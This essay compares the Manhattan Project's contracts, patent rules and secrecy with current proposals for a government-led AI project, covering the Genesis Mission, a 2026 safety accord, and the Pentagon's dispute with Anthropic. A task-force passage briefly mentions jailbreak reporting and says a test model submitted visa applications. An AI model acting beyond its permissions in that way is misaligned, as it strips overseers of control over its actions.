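DuPont designed, built and ran Hanford. At Oak Ridge the Army divided these jobs among several companies. Stone & Webster built Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, ran it. Kellex designed K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, and a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran it. Both operators took a normal fee, so their contracts are a better guide than DuPont's to what companies expected.

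The University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos and bought their supplies, while the Army controlled the site and Oppenheimer answered to Groves. Groves had wanted the scientists to join the Army as officers, but he gave up the idea after physicists such as Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected. Aschenbrenner raises the possibility of AI researchers on the military payroll, an arrangement that could meet similar objections.

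| Contractor | Payment | Who bore the financial risk | Who owned the inventions | When it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, Hanford | Costs plus $1 | Government, with a full indemnity | Government | 1946 |
| Union Carbide, K-25 | Costs plus a fee | Government | Government, probably with a licence for the company | 1984 |
| Tennessee Eastman, Y-12 | Costs plus a fee | Government | Government, probably with a licence for the company | 1947 |
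| University of California, Los Alamos | Costs | Government | Normally the government | 2006, when a consortium that included the university took over |

The entries on inventions for the last three contractors are inferences from the Army's general rules, which dealt with types of contract.

### The Chicago physicists and DuPont

Many of the physicists at Chicago had expected to design the plutonium reactors themselves. DuPont insisted on complete control, which reduced them to advisers. But under the 1943 understanding, the university had to agree to each major technical decision before DuPont acted on it.

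Eugene Wigner, who led Chicago's design group, thought DuPont was too slow and too cautious. He was right in the first big argument, which was about how to cool the reactor. DuPont began with helium gas, ran into serious difficulties, and changed to water, which Wigner's group had favoured.

Wigner's group and DuPont's engineers next argued over spare capacity. Wigner's group had calculated that a reactor needed about 1,500 tubes of uranium, arranged in a rough circle across the face of a square block of graphite. DuPont's engineers wanted to use the corners as well, which added 504 tubes. The physicists, who believed they were racing Germany, saw this as more drilling and piping for capacity their calculations did not call for.

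DuPont's engineers habitually left a margin for things they could not calculate. They had a particular reason to do so here, because John Wheeler, a physicist who worked with them, had worried that some fission products might absorb neutrons and weaken the chain reaction. The three parties also warned in the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* that by-products might "poison" a reactor. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge was too weak to show the problem, because it was designed for only 0.4 per cent of a Hanford reactor's capacity.

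Operators started the first Hanford reactor in late September 1944. After a few hours its power began to fall. They pulled out the control rods to compensate, but the reaction stopped within the day. Some hours later it restarted, then weakened again.

Wheeler and Fermi worked out the cause from the timing. Fission produces a form of iodine that decays over several hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. As the xenon built up, it absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about nine hours, so after a shutdown it gradually decayed until the reactor could start again, but the reactor then produced more.

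The remedy was to load more uranium, which would supply enough neutrons to sustain the chain reaction despite the xenon. The extra tubes gave DuPont room for a third more. Without them, its engineers would have had to alter an already radioactive block, which the three parties had called "difficult, if not impossible", or run the reactor well below its intended power. Either would have delayed the plutonium that reached Los Alamos in February 1945, though nobody can say by how long.

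Both the physicists and DuPont's engineers deserve credit, though the story is often told as one of sensible engineers rescuing overconfident physicists. Physicists had warned of poisoning in general and quickly identified xenon as the cause, while the engineers had not foreseen how strong the effect would be. The contract probably helped too, because the government was paying for the extra tubes and DuPont could afford to be cautious. A company working for a fixed price would have been tempted to accept the physicists' figure and save the money.

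### What the research contracts left behind

OSRD's contracts also changed where Americans invented things after the war. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all 2,254 contracts, which went to 461 contractors, and identified 3,137 patents on inventions OSRD funded. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

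The economists divided the country into "clusters", each of them one county in one field of technology. For every cluster they calculated the share of patents between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded, and then followed its patenting from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, their equation for each year *t* is:

ln(patents) = β*ₜ* × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect accounts for places that always patent more, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes. After these adjustments, β*ₜ* measures how closely patenting in a given year followed the wartime OSRD share. It did not rise before 1940, as it should have if OSRD had simply picked places that were already growing faster. It rose during the war, dipped briefly and then climbed for two decades. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had 20 per cent more patenting by 1960 and 30 per cent more by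 1970, relative to pre-war levels. By then the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main wartime radar laboratory, is an extreme case. Its communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their earlier level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

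Most of the later growth came from firms that had not been OSRD contractors, some of which were new and others of which had moved in from elsewhere. Gross and Sampat also found that clusters grew similarly whether they received much or little government research money after the war. They conclude that the wartime work created local concentrations of skill, which then attracted more research.

Gross and Sampat's evidence has limits. OSRD did not choose contractors at random, although they argue that it chose them for urgent military needs rather than commercial prospects. The effect came entirely from counties that were already in the top 5 per cent for patents before the war. Some of the growth may also have been invention moving between counties. However, in the most heavily funded fields, American patenting after the war grew over 50 per cent more than patenting in Britain and France, which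 is hard to explain by movement within the United States.

The study is weaker evidence about the bomb project, because most of the effect was in electronics and the Manhattan Project records added only 388 patents to the total. One likely reason for the larger effect in electronics is that radar engineers could take their skills to private companies, whereas no private company could own a power reactor for years after the war. The study also does not show which patent clause worked better, since it measures how much invention OSRD funded in each place, not the contract terms.

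### Ownership after the war

The McMahon Act of 1946 turned the wartime arrangement into peacetime law. The new Atomic Energy Commission owned all the fissionable material and almost all the plants that made it, but it still hired contractors to run the plants. Union Carbide took over Y-12 when Tennessee Eastman left, and the University of Chicago's wartime laboratory became Argonne National Laboratory, which the university continued to run. The government still uses this model. The University of California, for example, runs the national laboratory at Berkeley under a contract with the Department of Energy, which assigns the laboratory's missions.

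Even DuPont returned in 1950, when the Commission asked it to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont's president, Crawford Greenewalt, who had been its wartime link with the Chicago physicists, asked for full responsibility and a letter from Truman confirming that the work mattered to national security. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont would again be paid one dollar, on the same terms as at Hanford, and that the government had only just paid the first dollar. DuPont ran the plant until 1989.

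Patents remained in dispute. During the war, Senator Harley Kilgore complained that many contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development were keeping private rights to publicly funded research. The U.S. Senate's *Patent Policies of Government Departments and Agencies, 1960* (1960) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission had to take ownership of inventions from research it funded, while the Defense Department let contractors keep theirs. Defenders of the Defense Department's policy said that scientists would otherwise have no incentive to invent. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme and had worked under both systems, rejected this argument. In 1980 Congress adopted a uniform policy that generally let small businesses and non-profit contractors keep ownership of their inventions, ending an effort that the GAO, Congress's audit office, traces back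 to 1963.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own and operate reactors under licence and to hold patents on civilian inventions, but the government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel for another ten years. Companies were reluctant to build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which limited their liability and committed the government to covering part of the damages. This gave private owners some of the protection that DuPont had demanded as a contractor.

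## Does a government-led AI project exist, and what would one take?

By December 2026 the US government had announced no project to build AGI, and it did not direct any of the companies that were trying to build it. It was paying scientists to use AI, had collected safety promises from six companies and had set up two task forces. The official names make it harder to see that there was no announced AGI project, because President Trump began calling all AI "super intelligence" that autumn. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that he said he was banning the older term. The government web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists faster permits for data centres, exports of American technology and a competition for schools, but no programme to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

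A secret programme would not be on such a list, and Groves hid a far larger workforce from Congress than a frontier AI project would need. But a secret frontier project would also need enormous amounts of chips and electricity, and its several hundred researchers would have colleagues who noticed that they had gone.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission comes closest in name to a Manhattan Project for AI. Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its purpose, however, is to speed up the use of AI in science. Trump told the energy secretary to build a shared platform out of the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it on at least twenty problems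 in fields such as fusion, critical materials and semiconductors. The energy department would also train "scientific foundation models", large models built for research in particular fields. Such models could be very valuable without being close to AGI, for example by predicting how a new alloy behaves.

The Energy Department chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. The department said selection did not guarantee funding. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts the money available at $293 million, an average of about $1 million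 a project if these teams received all of it.

In October the Department of Energy added larger awards, which brought the total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Twelve teams shared $159 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. One will simulate a fusion machine, and another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. This could be worthwhile science, but none of the twelve teams is trying to build a more capable general-purpose model.

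Trump could not fund the Genesis Mission without appropriations from Congress, and both chambers rejected his request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, as FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported in November. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion in total, but Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that he was "limited by funding". He also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

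Companies had promised a further $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to their models. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. The most advanced technology in the mission therefore belongs to its suppliers. The research teams usually keep their inventions, while the government gets a right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. This arrangement resembles the "long form" patent clause that Roosevelt's officials tried to remove from the bomb project.

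### The accord and the task forces

Washington's dealings with the frontier companies rested mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to internal controls on their models, board oversight and audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

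The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum standards for internal controls, and would "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the world's AI computing capacity, did not sign the accord. The accord gives no official the power to order a company to stop using a model, even if an auditor finds a serious fault in it.

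Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. It is a task force of officials, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not function as a research laboratory. It held its first meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models.

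The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of them, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, was to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In June, Trump had rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under that order, the National Security Agency tests new models against a secret benchmark to decide which count as frontier models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* also describes this framework as voluntary, though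 with some sarcasm.

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force is a separate body, which Attorney General Todd Blanche created in a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six functions, including coordinating criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommending enforcement priorities and advising on legislation. Prosecutors must notify it about AI cases when it asks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force also took over the staff and open matters of a group that the previous attorney general had set up in January. In her memorandum creating that group, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), she quoted Trump's complaint that separate state rules produced "a patchwork of 50 different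 regulatory regimes". Blanche said that American innovators would continue to power AI development, which suggests he was not announcing a government-led project.

A government-led project may still follow. In 1940 the government's uranium programme consisted of Briggs's slow committee and $6,000. But that committee was deciding whether to fund something nobody else would build, whereas Clayton's task force is deciding what to do about something companies are already building with their own money.

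### Who is paying?

By December 2026 the leading companies had not come together in one project, and Congress had not appropriated the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner predicted. One trillion dollars would be more than 2,000 times the Senate's draft ceiling for Genesis. His forecast could still come true, because he did not expect the project to be under way until 2027 or 2028. Officials had become more worried about AI, as he said they would, but so far they had responded with reporting systems and audits.

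He was closer on the scale of the spending than on its source. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which used the Financial Times's count after the companies' first-quarter results. US GDP was about $30.8 trillion in 2025. The calculation is then:

$725 billion ÷ $30,800 billion = 2.4 per cent

The share of 2026 GDP will be slightly lower because the economy has grown. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked at 0.42 per cent of GDP in 1944, so these four companies planned to spend five to six times as much relative to the economy.

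The comparison is rough. The companies build data centres around the world, and some of their spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI. The wartime figure includes wages and running costs, which capital spending leaves out. The count also omits OpenAI, xAI and other large builders, and Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans later in the year. Many of the chips are imported, so the percentage measures the size of the effort, not its contribution to GDP. Still, even if American AI accounted for only 18 per cent of the $725 billion, the spending would exceed the Manhattan Project's peak share.

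The companies and their investors own what this money buys, along with the model weights and the algorithmic secrets. In 1944 the government could tell DuPont what to build because it was paying for Hanford and would own it, whereas in 2026 it was only one of the AI companies' many customers.

### What could the government order?

To direct a centralised AI project, officials would need the power to decide which models to train, who could use them and when to stop. The table ranks the main arrangements by how much of that power they would give officials.

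| Arrangement | What the government could order | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | The services and uses in the contract | A say over research or other customers |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for its orders, and information from companies | Clear power to demand a different model |
| Minority shareholding | Whatever rights come with the shares, often few | Control of the company |
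| Joint venture | Whatever the founding agreement allows, possibly including approval of training runs | Power over companies that refuse to join |
| Full ownership | Training, security, release or a complete stop | Power to keep the staff |

The Defense Production Act could help the government build an AI project, but it would not create one. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of its powers periodically. The best-known part lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business. If the Pentagon ordered 50,000 AI chips with the top-priority DX rating, the chipmaker would have to deliver them before chips it had promised to a cloud company, and the Pentagon would pay for them.

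Other parts of the Act let officials lend money, promise to buy a product so that companies will expand production, and demand information from industry. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the information powers to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Act can also protect companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate under an approved agreement, and the founders of a joint venture might need that protection.

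The government could plausibly use the Act to make a developer that ran short of computing capacity serve the Pentagon first. It is much less clear that the Act could force a company to change a model. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, or one on terms it does not normally offer. If ordered to retrain a model without its safeguards, a developer would say that the unrestricted model was a new product. The government could answer that it was the same product with some settings changed. Both positions are arguable, and the Act gives judges little guidance because it was written with steel and machine tools in mind.

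Buying shares would not necessarily give the government more control. When it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In a joint venture, the government's control would depend on the founding agreement. Officials might approve each training run and guard the weights while the companies continued to employ the researchers. Or the government might provide the site and the money and let the companies decide what to build. People could call either arrangement a Manhattan Project for AI, but the government would direct only the first.

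The president probably could not take full ownership of AI companies on his own authority. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize them without Congress. Congress could pass a law to take over AI companies, but the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation, and investors valued the leading developers at hundreds of billions of dollars. The researchers could also resign, as DuPont left Hanford.

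Regulation does not fit neatly into this ranking. Congress could require a licence for every large training run, which would let officials block a run without the government owning anything. But licensing would not let them order a company to build a particular model. It may therefore be enough to prevent a dangerous system, but not to build one before China does.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

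A dispute in early 2026 showed how much the government could get from an AI company with a purchase contract and a threat. In July 2025, the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

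Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the demand in a public statement on 26 February. He said officials had threatened both to remove the limits using the Defense Production Act and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory because they treated Claude as both essential to national security and a danger.

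The Pentagon's position was more reasonable than its threats. Officials said they had no plans for either use, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. A general who relied on Claude would not want a supplier's lawyers interpreting an ambiguous clause in the middle of a crisis. Anthropic answered that the law had not kept up with AI. For example, officials can lawfully buy a great deal of data about individuals, and an AI system could combine it into surveillance that no human staff could manage.

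On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, carrying out a threat that would hurt Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The Pentagon dropped its other threat, which might have given it access to an unrestricted Claude.

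Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two procurement laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and noted that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully, and neither was about the Defense Production Act.

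The government could hurt Anthropic but had not made it supply its product on the Pentagon's terms. It had less need to because it could turn to a competitor, which also made Anthropic's refusal a weak check on the Pentagon. The relationship did not break down completely. By October, Anthropic had signed Trump's accord and was contributing to Genesis.

### Would a single project be better?

Aschenbrenner's main argument for a project is security, which supports strict rules more clearly than it supports a single project. A government could move the work to guarded sites, vet the staff and pay for protection that no customer would pay for, but it does not have to merge the companies to do this. Defence contractors already guard classified work on their own premises under government rules, and Congress could require similar measures of AI developers. A merger would leave fewer places to guard,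 but it would also put all the companies' best methods where one well-placed spy could reach them.

His second argument, for a public chain of command, is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money and courts can hear complaints, but the public doesn't elect a company's chief executive. Even if Anthropic's two limits were good, another company could have chosen bad limits or dropped good ones for a large enough contract.

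A single project might weaken the institutions that are supposed to control it. Officials and soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and leaders who want to abuse their power normally need many people's help. Advanced AI could do much of that work. A president in charge of the only frontier project would then need fewer willing people and would have no outside supplier who might object. The Manhattan Project, which Congress funded largely without knowing it, is a worrying precedent. Even if the Senate confirmed the new project's leaders, as Aschenbrenner wants, senators would struggle to judge secret technical decisions, and classification would limit what they could tell voters.

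Concentrated power seems the most serious objection, because it would be so hard to undo. A later government can replace the managers of a project that wastes money and time, but if a small group used a decisive advantage in AI to escape elections and courts, there might be no later government able to correct the mistake.

The effect on competition is harder to judge. Several companies trying different methods may find one that a central planner would have rejected, as Groves's planners rejected the centrifuge. A government project could fund rival teams, as the Manhattan Project did, but someone would still decide which teams to cut. Competition is also part of what worries Aschenbrenner. If one company finds a dangerous flaw in its model and pauses, its rivals may catch up, whereas the director of a merged project could stop every American team at once. That is an advantage if the director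 is willing to stop them, though a director whom Congress had funded to beat China might not be.

A single American project could also provoke China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an open American bid for superintelligence would alarm rivals and lead to countermeasures, possibly including sabotage. Supporters can reply that China is already competing, so an official project would change little. Whether they are right depends on what Chinese leaders now believe. Those leaders could see American companies' spending as mostly commercial, but they would find it difficult to see a military project backed by trillions of dollars that way. American officials have already made the commercial interpretation somewhat less plausible by stating on the government's AI website that the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it.

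## What did wartime secrecy protect, and what did it cost?

Aschenbrenner's main reason for a government AI project is that companies cannot keep their work from Chinese spies. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid a workforce of more than 125,000 from most of Congress and the public, but they hid much less from the Soviet Union, which makes the project a less encouraging precedent than it first appears. The secrecy also began before the Army was involved. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Fermi's later remark that physicists started it, not generals, and that Szilard was mostly responsible.

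### The physicists try to stop publishing

Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, and handed his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. In January 1939 he asked Fermi to keep quiet about fission. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

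On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. Joliot-Curie's team and the Columbia physicists were the only groups then testing whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons that could keep a chain reaction going. Szilard said he might send a cable later if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing, but Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back its papers after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him.

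At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more practical scheme. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and Bohr agreed to help, though Bohr doubted that the scheme would work.

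Joliot-Curie refused, partly because he disliked secrecy on principle. He also doubted that everyone would comply, since the proposal seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If rivals published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He had also seen an American press release which wrongly suggested that scientists in Washington had already announced the main result. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart credits it with prompting the first official uranium research in Britain and Germany.

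One refusal ended the scheme, which might not have kept the secret for long anyway. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, once they knew about fission.

American physicists did set up a system of censorship a year later. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, but Briggs's committee did nothing, and an admiral at one of its meetings told the scientists to censor themselves if they wished. Then, in June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. At Szilard's request, Louis Turner of Princeton had just held back a paper predicting that this route would lead to a new material capable of fission. The Berkeley physicists had not seen the connection, and scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

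Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him any doubtful paper on fission. He would circulate it to a small committee, which would advise them whether to print it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* calls the arrangement "very successful" and stresses that it was voluntary. Germany was overrunning France at the time, which made it much easier to persuade people. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier.

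Secrecy could not hide what was already in print, and other physicists soon rediscovered some of what it did hide. According to Ord, German scientists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, two months after the Americans. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's secrecy efforts in detail, found that they had at best limited or ambiguous success.

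### Did the graphite secret hold Germany back?

People who think the censorship changed the war usually point to graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was very scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually took Szilard's side.

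In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in German graphite in Heidelberg. His figure was much higher than Fermi's, and he concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water and never had enough. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Mark and Scher quote a similar claim from an Oak Ridge history of classification.

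The claim depends on Bothe having been wrong about the graphite he had. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime results and found that he was mostly right. Both sides calculated absorption from how far neutrons spread through a block of graphite and how strongly carbon scatters them. Both used a scattering figure that was about a fifth too low, which made their absorption figures too high. The table shows absorption in millibarns, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron.

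| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX graphite, an early American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite, American, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT graphite, used in Fermi's first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

A German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work if neutron absorption exceeded 7.8 millibarns. Even after correction, the figure for Siemens graphite is almost at that limit, and a reactor built from it would have been impractically large. The graphite absorbed so many neutrons because it contained boron, a very strong absorber. Bothe missed the boron, but Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found it within a few months. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, its experts knew about the boron and judged that making purer carbon was impractical.

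They had reason to think so, because the purest graphite came from petroleum coke and American supplies to Germany had stopped in January 1940. The steel and aluminium industries also needed the available coke. The Americans had nearly given up on graphite too, until they found an exceptionally clean coke in Pennsylvania.

Publishing Fermi's figure might have led Bothe to suspect boron earlier. But it would have confirmed a number the Germans already had, since Heisenberg had predicted the same value, 3.0 millibarns, from theory. Soviet physicists also published a favourable result on graphite in an American journal in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the Germans noticed. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but Fermi's team wanted about 250 tons. The shortage of clean coke probably did far more than American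 secrecy to keep Germany from building a graphite reactor.

### Compartmentalisation and the Los Alamos exception

When Groves took over, he applied compartmentalisation, the rule that each person should know only what their task required. In his memoir he called it the heart of security. At Y-12, operators watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range without knowing they were enriching uranium. Scientists at one site needed permission to discuss their work with scientists at another. Groves thought the rule also made people concentrate on their own jobs.

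The rule limited how much any one spy could reveal. But it could also keep people from learning that someone elsewhere had solved their problem, or that their own results mattered to another group. This was especially awkward in designing the bomb. A chemist could not tell how pure to make the plutonium without knowing how impurities would affect the weapon, and the physicists who knew that were in another division.

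Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists at Los Alamos talk freely among themselves in exchange for tighter control around them. They lived behind fences on a remote mesa, with censored mail and restricted travel. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium for scientific staff, and newcomers in April 1943 heard lectures explaining that they were there to build a bomb. Technicians wore different badges and were told less. Even this compromise was too strict for Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, who resigned after about six weeks, citing Groves's security policy as a main reason.

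Sharing information within Los Alamos had considerable benefits. When implosion became urgent in 1944, Oppenheimer could reassign people who already understood much of the problem. The physicist Richard Feynman's memoir, *Los Alamos From Below*, gives a smaller example. Young soldiers were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they began working at night and inventing better methods. They had finished three problems in the previous nine months and finished nine in the next three months. Better procedures account for some of this ninefold increase in speed, but the soldiers devised some of those procedures themselves after learning what the numbers meant.

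### The danger at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalisation could also have killed people. As Feynman tells it, his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around containers of uranium in solution, and they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and were sure they would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount in solution start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, even though the solution would not explode like a bomb.

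Los Alamos sent Feynman to investigate, and he found things were worse than Segrè had thought. Workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of a wall that would not stop neutrons. The officers wanted safety rules without an explanation, but Feynman told them nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. They gave in after he added, on Oppenheimer's advice, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless its staff were "fully informed as to how it works" (quoted in Chemjobber 2013, *Process Wednesday*).

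Feynman told this story some thirty years later, and he was a practised storyteller. The Nuclear Museum and the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirm that he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety, but neither confirms the conversation. The weakness he describes is real either way. A need-to-know rule works only if the people applying it can tell who needs to know what, and those at Oak Ridge lacked the knowledge that would have shown them the danger.

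The danger remained after it was explained. In June 1958, long after the wartime rules had ended, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Y-12 and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

### What did Soviet spies pass on?

Three of the Soviet Union's sources worked at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, joined the British programme in 1941 and came to the laboratory with a British team in August 1944. He gave the Soviets very detailed documents on the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, described implosion and the purification of plutonium, and Ord dates his first delivery to October 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on details of components he had helped to make.

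Moscow had other sources. John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, sent it a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists were learning the report's contents. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet programme, noted that his latest batch of documents came to about 3,000 pages.

Compartmentalisation seems to have limited what Greenglass could reveal, because he knew only a machinist's share of the work. It could not have done much to limit Fuchs, whose job required him to know about implosion. The open discussion at Los Alamos probably helped him and Hall learn more, but even under Groves's strictest rule Fuchs could have given away his own calculations. Better vetting might have stopped him, since Groves had relied on the British, who had cleared Fuchs despite his communist past.

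Most estimates of the time the spies saved the Soviet Union before its first test in August 1949 fall between one year and about three. In 1951 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated the gain at 18 months or more. Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate. He cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who estimated two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 and might otherwise have had to wait until August 1945. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies' information.

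These figures are all estimates, and the Soviet shortage of uranium complicates them. At the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Kurchatov said that uranium captured in Germany brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Having a bomb design early saved his engineers little time while they were waiting for ore, and they still had to build the plants. Spying probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but Stalin could have had a bomb without it.

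### Germany, Congress and the public

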